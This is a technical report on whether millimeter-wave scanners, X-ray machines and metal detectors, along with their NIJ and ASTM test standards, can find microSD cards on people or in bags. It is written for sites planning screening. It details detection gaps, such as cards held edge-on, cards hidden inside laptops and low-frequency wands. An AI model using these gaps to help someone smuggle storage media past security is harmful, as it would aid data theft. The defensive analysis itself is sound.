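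When a wave hits a flat surface head-on, the reflected share of its power is |(1 − √ε)/(1 + √ε)|², according to *An Analytical Framework for Frequency-Dependent Electromagnetic Power Absorption in Biological Tissues* (Wang, Foley and Zhou, 2026). Here ε is the material's permittivity, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field. Skin has a high permittivity because it contains a lot of water. Calculations reviewed in *Human Exposure to Radiofrequency Energy above 6 GHz* (Hirata, Kodera and colleagues, 2020) imply that skin reflects about 46% of the power at 30 GHz and 30% at 100 GHz. *The Human Body and Millimeter-Wave Wireless Communication Systems* (2015) gives 34% to 42% at 60 GHz, depending on the model of skin.

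In *The Reflectance of Human Skin in the Millimeter-Wave Band*, Owda, Salmon and colleagues (2020) reported a much higher average reflectance than the other measurements, 61.5% in 50 volunteers at 80 to 100 GHz. Their passive sensor relied on the difference between skin and room temperature, which was probably only about 10 °C. An error of 3 °C in the apparent temperature would therefore explain the gap. Copper reflects almost all the radiation, so a continuous copper layer would look between 1.6 and 3.3 times as bright as skin at the same angle, depending on the frequency and on which reflectance figure is right.

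Etching the copper into tracks matters much less for a body scanner than for a metal detector. Gaps well under a millimeter wide are small compared with the scanner's 11 mm wavelength, so a dense pattern of copper still reflects much like a solid sheet, at least for waves whose electric field runs along the tracks.

The card's plastic can have the opposite effect. Plastics typically have a permittivity of 3 to 4 and reflect only about a tenth of the power or less. A 1 mm layer of such plastic directly on skin would reduce the reflection at 30 GHz from 46% to under 10%, because the reflections from its front and back surfaces nearly cancel. Parts of a card could therefore look brighter than skin and other parts darker. These differences could partly average out with cells 5.6 mm across, but more of them would remain with 2 mm cells.

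A slice of bare silicon 0.1 mm thick would be harder to see because, by the same kind of calculation, the skin and silicon together would reflect about 42% at 30 GHz, nearly the same as bare skin. A real memory chip has layers of fine wiring, which could make it considerably brighter, depending on how densely the wiring covers its face.

The card's edges provide another clue. The scanner measures phase, so it can detect steps much smaller than its depth resolution. If the card raises the reflecting surface by 1 mm, the wave's round trip is 2 mm shorter, which is 18% of a wavelength at 27 GHz and half a wavelength at 75 GHz. At 75 GHz, the reflections from the card and the skin next to it are therefore opposite in phase, and where both fall in the same cell they partly cancel, leaving a dark outline. The body's curvature also changes the phase across bare skin, but gradually.

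Detection also depends on the angle of the surface, because a flat object sends most of its reflection in one direction and the scanner needs an antenna there to receive it. At 27 GHz, a card is only slightly longer than the wavelength, so its reflection spreads over roughly 40 degrees, compared with about 15 degrees at 75 GHz. The higher band gives a sharper image but depends more on having antennas at many angles.

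Passive scanners have less contrast indoors. They measure the radiation that skin emits plus what it reflects from the room, while metal mostly reflects the room. Given the reflectance figures above, skin at 33 °C in a 22 °C room looks only about 4 to 8 °C warmer than metal.

### Buttons, folds and sweat

Many harmless objects produce signals of the same size. A shirt button 11 mm across covers about three cells at 24 to 30 GHz, compared with the card's five. A metal trouser button 17 mm across covers seven and reflects as well as copper does. At 70 to 80 GHz, a button's round outline may distinguish it from a card if the software uses shape.

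Clothing is nearly transparent to these waves, but each layer reflects a little. A fold stacks several layers with air between them, and their reflections can add up to a bright line or patch. The scanner cannot separate a fold lying close to the body from the skin because its depth resolution is only 15 to 25 mm. McMakin and colleagues note that lower frequencies get through layered clothing better and produce less clutter, which partly offsets the advantage of sharper images at higher frequencies.

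Folds and hollows of the body cause another error, because a wave can bounce off two angled surfaces before returning. It travels farther than a directly reflected wave, so the computer puts its source in the wrong place. McMakin and colleagues reduce these errors with circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. Each bounce reverses the direction of rotation, so a receiver that accepts only the reversed direction keeps single reflections and rejects double ones.

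Sweat can make skin more reflective. Owda and colleagues wetted the hands of 12 volunteers and waited two to four minutes, until no water was visible. Reflectance was still 8 percentage points higher than on dry skin on the back of the hand, and 15 points higher on the palm. By their figures, a perfect mirror would reflect 38 points more than dry skin. If solid copper is treated as a perfect mirror, a damp patch could have between a fifth and two fifths of its contrast.

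These small signals are harder to separate from false alarms because the body is so large. Skin with an area of 1.8 square meters contains about 11,000 patches the size of a microSD card. If the software wrongly marked one patch in 10,000, it would average about one false alarm per person. To stop no more than 5% of people without a card, it could wrongly mark only about one patch in 200,000. This assumes that errors in different patches are independent, which is a simplification because buttons and folds appear in predictable places. Software can be trained to ignore those places, but then it is less likely to find a card there.

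### Why the waves stop at the skin

Water absorbs millimeter waves strongly because its molecules keep turning to follow the changing electric field and lose the energy as heat. Hirata and colleagues give a penetration depth in skin, where the power has dropped to 37% of its surface value, of 0.43 mm at 30 GHz and 0.18 mm at 100 GHz. The outer skin layers are typically about 1.5 mm thick, so they absorb most of what enters.

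The wave must also return to the scanner, so if an object lay under 5 mm of tissue like skin, the wave would cross 10 mm of tissue in total. At 30 GHz, less than one part in 10 billion of its power would remain. No realistic increase in transmitter power would make up for that loss. Fat contains less water and absorbs less, but the wave has to get through the skin first.

Lower frequencies do not solve the problem, because at 6 GHz the penetration depth is still only 3.7 mm and the wavelength is 50 mm, more than three times the length of a card. Millimeter waves do not pass through metal either, so a site has to inspect permitted objects with metal cases separately from the person, usually by X-ray.

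### The X-ray shadow of a memory card

A baggage X-ray machine has a shielded enclosure, usually made of lead, which stops most of the radiation and keeps people out, as *Radiation-Emitting Products* explains. It can therefore use far more radiation per image than a body scanner.

In a uniform material, the share of X-rays that gets through is e^(−μx), where x is the thickness and μ is the attenuation coefficient. The coefficient grows with the material's density and, especially at lower energies, with the atomic number of its elements. For several layers, the values of μx add up. The table uses standard coefficients at two energies typical of baggage machines, given in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Its values are for a card assumed to contain 40 µm of copper, 0.5 mm of silicon and 0.4 mm of molding compound, which together would weigh about 0.37 g.

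| Object, seen face-on | X-rays removed at 60 keV | X-rays removed at 100 keV |
|---|---|---|
| Copper in the card | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Silicon in the card | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Molding compound in the card | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Whole microSD card | 11% | 5% |
| Bare memory chip, 0.1 mm thick | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| USB plug shell, two steel walls of 0.3 mm | 43% | 16% |

The card should appear as a faint but distinct rectangle when it lies alone in an empty tray, about as dark as 5 mm of water at 60 keV. At 1 square millimeter per pixel, it fills about 165 pixels. The shadow of a bare chip is fifteen times fainter, and an operator could easily overlook it. The plug of a USB stick is much darker than either.

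A card inside a laptop still removes the same share of the X-rays that reach it at a given energy, but the batteries, screws and circuit boards around it create much larger differences in brightness. Metal also absorbs more of the low-energy X-rays, so the remaining beam has a higher average energy, at which the card's contrast is closer to 5% than to 11%. An operator who sees the card may well mistake it for part of the computer, because the laptop's own memory chips are made of the same materials, and one common package for built-in flash storage measures 11.5 × 13 mm, almost the size of a microSD card.

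### Material colors and multiple views

Dual-energy machines measure the beam at lower and higher energies and compare the results. Water attenuates X-rays about 1.2 times as strongly at 60 keV as at 100 keV. The ratio is about 1.7 for silicon and 3.5 for copper. The software estimates an average atomic number from this ratio and chooses a color, typically orange for organic materials, green for light metals and similar substances, and blue for heavier metals such as copper and steel.

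The card described above has a ratio of about 2.2, which is between those of silicon and copper. It would appear green or blue, depending on how much copper it contains and where the manufacturer sets the boundary between the two colors. The color helps distinguish the card from clothes or food, which are mostly orange, but hardly helps distinguish it from a circuit board. The color also depends on everything else along the same line through the bag, so a card behind a steel plate takes on the color of the steel.

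A single-view machine projects the whole bag onto one flat image. A multi-view machine adds images from other directions, where objects that overlapped in the first may appear separately. Seen face-on, a card casts a wide, faint shadow. A 60 keV beam passing edge-on through 11 mm of card loses about 70% of its strength, so the card shows up as a thin dark line. Having both views improves the chance that the card will stand out in at least one, although the dark line can also look like a pin or a wire.

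Computed tomography (CT) machines take images from many angles and calculate the attenuation in each small block of the bag, called a voxel. This removes the overlap between objects rather than just shifting it. With 1 mm voxels, a microSD card would be a sheet about one voxel thick, with an attenuation close to that of aluminum. With 2 mm voxels, each voxel containing part of the card would average it with its surroundings, and the contrast would fall by about half. Dense metal nearby also causes streaks in the reconstructed image that can hide something this thin.

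CT is most useful when the card is loose in a bag or in a cavity where no electronics belong. CT alone cannot show whether a particular chip belongs inside a laptop, so a site needs a reference for comparison, such as a scan of a laptop of the same model that its staff have already opened and checked.

### Seeing inside the body with X-rays

A transmission X-ray body scanner works like a single-view baggage machine, but a person's body absorbs or scatters nearly all of the beam. At 100 keV, only about 1.4% of the X-rays pass straight through 25 cm of tissue.

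An object inside the body also displaces tissue that would have absorbed some X-rays. At 100 keV, this reduces the card's contrast from 5% to about 3%, which is the contrast that 2 mm of extra tissue would produce. Bone, food and pockets of gas cause much larger variations. The difficulty is similar to that of the laptop, but a laptop can be opened for inspection.

The radiation dose determines how much random noise the image contains. The lowest dose category in the American standard allows at most 0.25 microsieverts (µSv) per screening. At that dose, roughly 5,000 X-rays enter each square millimeter of the body and about 70 come out the other side. Over an area the size of a microSD card, the number that come out varies randomly by about 1%. The card's signal is about three times this noise, which is a small margin because the software or operator has to check many card-sized patches. At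 10 µSv, the signal would be about 20 times the noise, and the main obstacle would be the body's anatomy. The signal from a bare chip inside the body would be weaker than the noise at the lower dose and barely stronger than it at the higher one. These are order-of-magnitude estimates that ignore scattered X-rays and assume the detector counts all the others.

IEC's international safety standard, *Radiation protection instrumentation* (2024), covers radiation dose and electrical safety but excludes image quality and detection performance. A separate IEC standard (2024) describes how to measure the imaging performance of scanners used to find objects on or inside the body. A buyer can ask a vendor for those measurements, but a site would still need trials with storage media.

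### What daily screening does to the dose

The American standard is the Health Physics Society's *Radiation Safety for Personnel Security Screening Systems Using X-Ray or Gamma Radiation* (2009), known as ANSI/HPS N43.17. The society reaffirmed this edition in 2018, according to its list of standards. The standard defines a general-use scanner as one that delivers at most 0.25 µSv per screening, and a limited-use scanner as one that delivers more than that but no more than 10 µSv. The yearly limit of 250 µSv applies to both.

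North Carolina Administrative Code's *Security Screening Equipment Requirements for Government Use Only* gives the same three limits, but US federal guidance hosted by EPA (2008) uses an older general-use limit of 0.1 µSv per scan. State of Tennessee's *Personnel Security Screening Checklist* (2024) confusingly prints the general-use limit under a heading for limited-use systems, although its own definitions allow those systems up to 10 µSv. The form defines a screening as all the scans needed to cover every side of the body, so two images of the same person share one allowance.

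The yearly limit comes from a broader recommendation for the public. According to the National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Backscatter X-Ray Machines* (2015), the US advisory council on radiation protection recommends no more than 1,000 µSv a year from all sources other than natural background and medicine. If nobody has added up a person's other exposures, the council recommends that sources under one operator's control contribute at most a quarter of that amount.

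The table applies the limits to an employee who is scanned on entry and exit for 250 shifts a year, a total of 500 screenings.

| | General-use limit | Limited-use limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dose per screening | 0.25 µSv | 10 µSv |
| Yearly dose at two screenings per shift | 125 µSv | 5,000 µSv |
| Compared with the 250 µSv yearly limit | half | 20 times |
| Screenings allowed per year | 1,000 | 25 |

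Routine screening with a general-use scanner fits within the limit. By FDA's comparison, one screening is equivalent to less than 42 minutes of natural background radiation, so 500 screenings add up to about two weeks of it. But an employee who also leaves the building for lunch is screened four times per shift, or 1,000 times a year, which is exactly the limit. Smiths Detection's *B-SCAN* page, which advertises transmission scanners, states that with general-use models there is effectively no need to monitor how often a person is screened. This is reasonable for visitors, but not for staff who may go in and out several times a day.

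A scanner at the top of the limited-use range would use up the employee's yearly allowance in fewer than 13 shifts, so it is suitable only for occasional checks. If a site screened everyone on the way in and out with a general-use scanner at its maximum dose, each person would have 125 µSv left for the year, enough for 12 limited-use screenings at 10 µSv each. The site would have to record each of these. Alternatively, it could use a limited-use scanner at no more than 0.5 µSv for all 500 screenings, but it would lose most of the improvement in the image.

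Local law may prohibit the use of transmission X-ray scanners on staff. The North Carolina Administrative Code permits X-ray screening of people only in jails, prisons and similar institutions, so a data center there could not scan its staff this way even at the lowest dose.

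## Laboratory standards and tests for metal detectors

Metal detectors don't expose people to X-rays, so a site can use them on every employee at every entry and exit. Public standards for testing them specify which objects to pass through the detector, where and how fast, and how often it must sound an alarm. The test objects are weapons, tools and metal spheres, so any conclusion about storage media must be inferred from results for those objects.

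### The US walk-through standard of 2003

*Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003) sets out the US National Institute of Justice's requirements for walk-through detectors, known as NIJ Standard 0601.02. A detector can qualify for one or more of three object size classes. The manufacturer chooses the settings for each class, and the test results apply to those settings.

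| Size class | What it represents | Test objects | Harmless items in the false alarm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | handguns | replica handgun in three metals | coins, keys, watch, belt buckle, eyeglasses, cigarette pack |
| Medium | knives with blades over 7.5 cm | replica knife in two metals | belt buckle, eyeglasses |
| Small | small weapons and tools for defeating security devices | replica handcuff key in two metals, small knife of non-magnetic stainless steel, Phillips screwdriver bit | none |

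The knife in the small class replaces the .22 caliber round in Paulter's 2002 article. The class covers items that can injure a person or defeat a security device. A memory card does neither, and none of the test objects resembles one.

In the main test, a robot carries each object through the empty portal in a straight line at 1 m/s. A rectangular block with mounting holes holds the object in up to nine orientations. The robot first uses nine positions based on the body of an average man, from the ankles to the top of the head. It then moves through a grid of points 5 cm apart, from 20 cm left of center to 20 cm right, and from 5 to 180 cm above the floor. The grid has 324 points, which means 2,916 passes for an object tested in all nine orientations. The detector must sound an alarm on every pass.

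The tester then finds the combination of object, orientation and position that gave the weakest signal among the nine body positions, and does the same for the grid. For both combinations, the detector must sound an alarm at 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s, a range from a slow shuffle to a jog. It must also detect the object 50 times in a row at 1 m/s, with no more than five seconds between passes and no adjustment. Using the weakest combinations makes the test much stricter than one that averages over the whole portal.

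### What 50 detections in 50 passes can prove

The lower limit of about 94% given earlier for a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the detection probability at which 50 detections in a row would have a 5% chance. If the probability is p and the passes are independent, that chance is p⁵⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.05^(1/50), or 0.942. Raising the lower limit to 99% at the same confidence would take 299 passes without a miss.

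A detector that finds the object 98% of the time has a 36% chance of passing. At 95% the chance is 8%, and at 90% it is 0.5%. If a manufacturer ran the test ten times on the 95% detector and reported only the best run, it would have a better than even chance of reporting a perfect score.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the 50 passes are a fair sample of what happens at a checkpoint. The same robot moves the same object along the same line for a few minutes. If the object's signal is well above the detection threshold, the alarm will sound every time, and another 500 passes would add little information. The 94% figure accounts only for random noise in one detector, at one setting, with one object, and not for changes in the object, its angle or the way a person walks.

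### False alarms in the small class

The tester makes the 25 passes with harmless items without readjusting the detector. This is also a small sample, so a detector that gives five alarms, the most allowed, could have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 38%, at 95% confidence.

The larger gap is that the small class has no harmless items. A portal can qualify for this class even if it sounds an alarm for every watch, belt buckle and bunch of keys. The replica watch in the large class is a 28 g stainless steel disc, about 3 cm across and 5 mm thick. A portal sensitive enough to find a handcuff key will almost certainly respond to this disc, so people have to remove their metal items before walking through a portal at small-class settings.

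All three classes include a check for alarms caused by the body. A "clean tester", who carries no significant metal, walks through the center of the portal once, and the detector must not sound an alarm. The tester must not have metal zippers or buttons, surgical implants, or shoes with metal supports. One pass without an alarm is very weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because at 95% confidence it rules out only rates above 95%.

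Another test is more relevant to a computing site with steel doors near its checkpoint. A 1 × 2 m steel panel swings through a half circle, and its nearest edge comes within 2 m of the portal. The detector must not alarm while the panel moves, and must still detect its test objects.

### Why spheres replaced replicas for wands

NIST's engineers later found that flat or elongated replicas were poor test objects for handheld detectors. In 2019, NIST reported that turning an object by as little as five degrees could make it undetectable, especially if it was thin, like a razor blade. It attributed this partly to the simple shape of a handheld detector's magnetic field. NIST's 2003 standard for these detectors, NIJ 0602.02, had used a razor blade as a test object.

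A five-degree turn can matter this much only when a thin object is nearly edge-on. Because of the double effect of tilting described earlier, turning a thin plate from 10 degrees off edge-on to 5 cuts its signal to a quarter, and turning it the last five degrees removes almost all of what remains. Turning the plate five degrees from its best position reduces the signal by less than 1%.

A replica mounted a few degrees away from its least detectable position can therefore make a wand look better than it is. *Test object for accurate and reproducible measurement of the detection response* (Paulter, Larson and Ely, 2016) discusses spheres as the solution, since a sphere has no orientation. According to NIST, the idea came from members of a working group at ASTM International, a standards organization.

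The move to ASTM standards also fixed a problem with how replica materials were specified. The 2003 NIJ standards named the alloy for each replica but not its conductivity or magnetic permeability, which determine the signal. The newer wand standard specifies both. Its aluminum must have a conductivity of 27.8 million siemens per meter, within about 12%, and its steel must have a relative permeability of 270, plus or minus 30.

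For small threats such as blades and keys, NIST recommended a steel sphere 5 mm across and an aluminum one 8 mm across. For guns and bombs, the diameters were 45 mm for steel and 70 mm for aluminum. The steel spheres are smaller because magnetic steel is easier to detect.

Spheres make wands easier to compare, but they don't test how an object's angle affects detection. A memory card is a thin plate, so it is hard to find edge-on, when its signal nearly disappears. A wand that detects an 8 mm sphere on every pass may still miss a card at some angles. NIST also mentions concern within the working group about whether spheres suit the wide variety of wand designs.

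### How testing a portal went from 9,000 hours to 66

Walk-through detectors are difficult to test because people move in so many ways. Laboratories first used volunteers, who never walk through a portal exactly the same way twice. They then used refrigerator-sized robots, which repeat a straight path precisely but do not move like people. Some laboratories programmed their robots to imitate human movement and also tested many orientations. NIST calculated that testing every combination of object, orientation, entry point, speed and path would take almost 9,000 hours, or more than a year of nonstop testing.

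Its researchers then took measurements to find out which of these variables a test could leave out. They concluded that a test needed only one speed instead of three or four, and one path instead of ten. Of the six orientations of each object, they kept only the least detectable, which they could predict from the object's shape. The whole procedure took 66 hours with six test objects.

The shorter test is good for comparing products, but it does not predict how well a portal will work at a checkpoint. NIST found that a person's height, build, speed and path can all change the alarm signal, and it lists head and arm movements as other factors that affect detection. These differences matter little for a gun, whose signal is far above the alarm threshold. If a portal can detect a memory card at all, the card's signal is probably close to the threshold, so a different walking speed or path could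 determine whether the alarm sounds.

The choice of test objects reflects who asked for the tests. Paulter, Larson and Palm (2000), in *A Measurement System for Characterizing the Detection Performance of Metal Detectors*, describe a robotic system that NIST built. They based the metal objects they used with it on items that police and prison agencies had defined as threats. Ely and Barry (2020), in *Test Objects for the Accurate and Reproducible Evaluation of the Threat Detection*, argued that laboratories cannot realistically test every threat and have to use objects that represent whole classes. They also wrote that making sure a portal detects a particular threat requires testing with that threat. These standards do not yet have a class for storage media, so making sure a portal detects a memory card requires testing with that card.

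### The ASTM standard for portals

ASTM's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (F3566-22, 2022) has eight size classes instead of three and uses replicas of threats, not spheres. Size-1 represents very large steel handguns and metal bomb parts. Size-8, the smallest, represents knives with blades up to about 5.7 cm and .22 caliber rounds, and ASTM associates it with prisons.

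| | NIJ 0601.02 | ASTM F3566-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest class | handcuff key, small knife, screwdriver bit | short knives, .22 caliber rounds |
| Required detection | every position, then 50 of 50 at the weakest | average of at least 95%, at 95% confidence |
| Alarms for harmless items | at most 5 in 25 passes | under 15%, at 95% confidence |
| Classes with harmless items | large and medium | Size-1 to Size-3 |
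| Alarms for a person without metal | none in one pass | at most 1%, at 95% confidence |

The ASTM standard is stricter than the NIJ standard about false alarms from the body. Its 1% limit requires hundreds of passes, whereas the NIJ procedure has only one. Its test of harmless items is also more realistic, because the tester attaches them to a dummy that conducts electricity about as well as a human body. But this test leaves out the five smallest classes, the same gap as in the NIJ standard. The ASTM standard also sets no minimum throughput for classes smaller than Size-4. A site therefore can't tell from a Size-8 certificate whether watches and keys will set off the portal, or how many people per minute it can handle.

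ASTM's detection requirement is looser than the NIJ's in one respect, because it is an average over the whole portal. The smallest allowed portal, 71 cm wide and 195 cm high, has 520 grid positions under ASTM's formula. A detector that always missed the object at 20 of these positions and always found it at the other 500 would average 96%, but it would fail the NIJ standard. The ASTM procedure records results for each position, so a buyer can ask the vendor for them.

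In March 2024, ASTM's *Withdrawal of F1468-04a(2018) With Replacement F3566-22* (2024) proposed withdrawing F1468, an older standard for weapons detectors, and replacing it with F3566. A vendor that still cites F1468 is citing requirements that ASTM wrote F3566 to replace.

### The ASTM standards for wands and gloves

ASTM's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Hand-Held Metal Detectors* (F3278-20, 2020) covers wands. ASTM's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Hand-Worn Metal Detectors* (F3020-20, 2020) covers detectors that a guard wears like a glove or straps to the palm. NIST notes that hand-worn detectors are typically less sensitive than wands but leave both hands free for a pat-down.

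Both standards have four classes with the same names, but they use different spheres and distances. Sphere diameters are for aluminum and then steel.

| Class | What it represents | Wand: spheres | Wand: distance | Glove: spheres | Glove: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | handguns | 40 and 25 mm | 8 cm | 70 and 45 mm | 1.5 cm |
| Medium | knives with blades over 7.5 cm | 15 and 12 mm | 4 cm | 40 and 25 mm | 1 cm |
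| Small | shorter knives, handcuff keys, handgun rounds | 9 and 7 mm | 2 cm | 24 and 15 mm | 1 cm |
| Very small | razor blades, hypodermic needles | 6 and 4 mm | 0.5 cm | 8 and 5 mm | 0.5 cm |

Class names mean different things for glove and wand detectors, so a buyer who compares only the names could be badly misled. The aluminum test sphere for the "small" class of gloves has 19 times the volume of the one for the "small" class of wands. The 5 and 8 mm spheres that NIST recommended for small threats belong to the "very small" class for gloves, and the wand standard uses even smaller spheres.

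In each class, the detector must find the spheres with an average probability of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. In the main test, the sphere moves past the detector at 0.5 m/s. A second test applies the same requirement at other speeds, from 0.05 to 1 m/s for wands and from 0.2 to 1 m/s for gloves.

ASTM calculates the minimum number of passes as z²p/(1 − p), where p is the required probability of detection and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a probability of 95%, this approximation gives 52. By the exact calculation used above for the NIJ test, 52 detections in 52 passes support a probability of 94.4%, and supporting 95% requires 59 detections in 59 passes. The difference has little effect on the wand test, because the tester makes at least ten passes at each position, or about 440 passes with the two spheres for the very small class.

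ASTM warns that a pass applies only to the unit tested, at the time of the test. Confidence in other units of the same model requires a separate program of repeated checks. ASTM still listed F3278-20 as active in March 2026.

The 2020 edition dropped a false-alarm test that would have been useful for finding memory cards. The previous edition limited false alarms near the body to 5%, measured by sweeping the wand about 5 mm above a metal-free torso or a block of material with similar conductivity. Under the current edition, a wand can meet the very small class without evidence that it avoids false alarms near skin at the sensitivity that class requires.

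ASTM suggests an optional check that partly fills the gap. At the start of each eight-hour shift, a guard waves the wand over a metal-free hand and then over a test object in the palm. If the wand keeps sounding an alarm for the empty hand or keeps missing the object, it is not working properly. The agency can choose the test object, so a site could use a microSD card.

### What a certificate means for a microSD card

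The very small class for wands is the closest of these to a test with a memory card. Its aluminum sphere weighs about 0.3 g, while a card probably contains tens of milligrams of copper. Weight is a poor guide to the signal because a thin sheet responds very differently from a solid ball. The table therefore compares the sphere with the copper disc that represented a card in the earlier estimates, which is 10 mm across and 35 µm thick. It uses the same formulas and units as those estimates, with the disc facing the coil.

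| Frequency | 6 mm aluminum sphere (mm³) | Copper disc (mm³) | Sphere ÷ disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 22 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 kHz | 104 | 38 | 2.7 |
| 100 kHz | 146 | 250 | 0.6 |

A wand that only just detects the sphere should also detect the disc if it works at 100 kHz, but at 10 kHz or below it would miss the disc, even at the test distance of half a centimeter. Two wands with the same certificate can therefore differ in whether they find a card, so a buyer should ask for the operating frequency.

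A real card will often give a weaker signal than the disc, because etching divides its copper into separate pieces and because the card may not face the wand. Guards also rarely hold a wand as close as half a centimeter. Moving the wand from there to 3 cm away would weaken the signal by a factor of about 2.4 for a coil 10 cm across and about 90 for a coil 3 cm across. A small coil can therefore do very well in the very small class and still be a poor choice for searching through a thick jacket.

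Portal certificates are much less informative. An 8 mm sphere of the aluminum alloy used in the wand standard gives about 7 times the disc's signal at 10 kHz and 23 times at 1 kHz, and a .22 caliber round contains more metal than that sphere. A portal just sensitive enough to detect its smallest certified object would probably miss a card by a wide margin. Some certified portals may be more sensitive than the test requires, but a pass does not show by how much. A small-class or Size-8 certificate is therefore no reason to expect a portal to find cards, though it does not prove that the portal will miss them.

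A site could raise the sensitivity until the portal responds to a card. The false-alarm results in the certificate would then no longer apply, because the manufacturer measured them at the certified setting. The tests with the body and the swinging door would need to be repeated at the new setting, and any harmless items that staff are allowed to keep would need to be tested too.

The standards provide most of what a site needs for its own trials. ASTM encourages users to add their own requirements, and its wand standard includes a method for objects that are not spheres. The tester moves the object past the wand in each chosen orientation, at positions half a centimeter apart, at least ten times per position. Testing a card in three orientations takes about 660 passes, or roughly an hour with a robot. The method averages all the results, which can hide differences between orientations, so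 the site should also look at each orientation separately. For example, a wand that always finds the card face-on but never finds it in either edge-on orientation would score 33%.

The NIJ and ASTM standards for portals both require a connector that outputs the detector's signal strength. A site can use this connector to measure a card's signal even when no alarm sounds, and compare it with the signals from staff who carry no metal. If the two ranges overlap heavily, lowering the threshold will mostly produce false alarms. If they are well separated, the site can set a threshold between them and measure the detection rate with people walking through. Supporting a detection rate of 95% takes at least 59 passes without a miss, and the person, walking speed, card position and card orientation should vary between passes.

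## Experiments with body scanners and baggage X-ray

Experiments with body scanners usually involve volunteers in ordinary clothes, which makes them more realistic than tests in which a robot carries objects through a metal detector. Most of the volunteers carried guns, knives or bottles. The objects most similar to a memory card were coins, cigarette lighters, key chains and phones, so any conclusions about storage media have to be inferred.

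### Volunteers with hidden objects

*mmAnomaly* (Toha, Monjur and Lu, 2026) combined a millimeter-wave radar with a camera to find metal objects on people walking past. *Enhancing concealed object detection in active THz security images with adaptation-YOLO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed images from a terahertz scanner, which uses waves shorter than a millimeter. Two older experiments, *Towards large-scale single-shot millimeter-wave imaging for low-cost security inspection* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2024) and one by Meng and colleagues, scanned people standing still. The prototype built by Meng and colleagues could separate metal strips 6 mm wide.

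| Experiment | Waves | People | Scans | Most card-like objects | Tested on people absent from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toha and colleagues | millimeter waves | 7 | about 1,200 | none (three metal weapon shapes) | not reported |
| Cheng and colleagues | terahertz, 0.1–1 mm | 10 | 3,157 | lighters, key chains, phones | not reported |
| Bian and colleagues | 32–37 GHz | 10 of 14 volunteers | 1,934 | phones | not reported |
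| Meng and colleagues | 27.0–32.8 GHz | members of the team | 11 shown | coin, phone | people read the images |

None of the four gives a false alarm rate per person, so a site cannot use them to predict how many of its staff a scanner would stop.

Members of the team hid ten kinds of object, one at a time, in a thick down jacket. All ten showed up in the images, and in eight of the ten images the team could also make out a coin in a pocket, which is the most encouraging result for finding memory cards. One of the objects was a ceramic knife about 1 mm thick, the same thickness as a microSD card, and it looked brighter than the body around it. An object that thin can therefore be visible if it covers enough area. But the people judging the images belonged to the team that had hidden the objects and, unlike a guard at a checkpoint, knew what to look for.

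Bian and colleagues wanted to make scanners cheaper by using fewer antennas. Their shortest target was 7 cm long, 14 times the scanner's resolution of 5 mm, whereas a microSD card is only three times that resolution. With a tenth of the antenna positions, the scanner still found the targets, although its resolution worsened to 6 mm. People also had to stand within about 15 cm of the right spot from side to side, compared with 40 cm with a quarter of the antenna positions. The lower resolution hardly matters for a phone, but it means that about 30% fewer resolution cells cover a memory card. A cheaper scanner could therefore pass the same weapons tests as an expensive one and still be worse at finding cards. Bian and colleagues also recommend that people take off leather, wool and fur before a scan, so a site's rules about what people must take off affect how well its scanner works.

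In the terahertz images, software found phones with an average precision of 78.9%, key chains with 61.6% and cigarette lighters with 35.6%. Average precision is the share of the software's detections that are correct, averaged over settings from strict ones that find few objects to loose ones that find most. Lighters were the most common hidden object in the images, with 163 examples, so their low score is probably due to their small size rather than a lack of examples. Memory cards are even smaller, so they would probably be hard to find too.

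The exact figures are less reliable than they look. Cheng and colleagues list earlier published results for the same images, which range from 43% to 64% for lighters and from 11% to 14% for leather wallets. Their own runs gave 80% to 92% for wallets. Such a large gap suggests that the teams split or scored the images differently. The test set was also small, with only about 33 lighters and 16 wallets if the split was even.

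The team split the images into training and test sets but does not mention separating them by person. With only ten volunteers, nearly everyone in the test images must also have appeared in the training images, so the software could have learned what those ten bodies looked like without hidden objects. Toha and colleagues went further and tested their system on clothing and rooms that were not in its training images. Its scores stayed high, but they report no such test with new people.

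Memory cards are harder to find with passive scanners. *A Multi-Scale Edge-Preserving Decomposition and Fusion Framework for Multi-Polarization Passive Millimeter-Wave Imaging* (2026) describes passive imaging with two volunteers and five types of object, at 70 to 110 GHz and a distance of 2.5 m. By the standard lens formula, the scanner's 46 cm wide lens could resolve details of about 22 mm at best, so a microSD card would fill less than half of one spot in the image. If metal looks 4 to 8 °C cooler than skin indoors, the card would make that spot look at most 2 to 3 °C cooler. The sensor could register this, since its noise was below 0.5 °C, but the card would appear as a faint blur with no recognizable shape.

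### High scores without a false alarm rate

Toha and colleagues report an F1 score of about 94% for their system, against 72% to 73% for three other methods. The F1 score combines precision with the probability of detection and is high only if both are high. In this experiment, it measures how often the software placed the object in the correct one of eight body regions.

The system also had an average position error of 16 mm, but this doesn't show that it could outline a memory card, because the researchers calculated the error from fixed distances between the eight regions. If 94% of the answers are exactly right and the other 6% are wrong by about 27 cm, the average is 16 mm.

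Before building the system, the team tried three existing detectors on the radar data alone. They compared frames with and without a hidden object and counted how often the frame with the object got the higher score. The average was 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding information about clothing and surroundings raised the figure to 64–69% in the examples they give. They added a camera because a thick jacket can change the reflections as much as a hidden object does. On the same measure, the finished system was only modestly better than its rivals at finding objects under clothing. The researchers attribute this to the natural variation in reflections from people who carry nothing.

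The three existing detectors nevertheless had an average precision of 82%, which the team considers a partial success. But a detector that scores frames at random has an average precision equal to the share of frames that contain an object, so the 82% probably means that about four fifths of the test frames contained one.

The share of people in a test who carry a card can greatly affect such scores. Suppose a scanner detects 94% of the people carrying a card and gives a false alarm for 6% of the others. If half the people carry a card, precision and the F1 score are both 94%. If only one person in 1,000 does, the scanner produces about 60 false alarms for each correct one. Precision falls to 1.5% and the F1 score to 3%, even though the scanner's detection and false alarm rates haven't changed.

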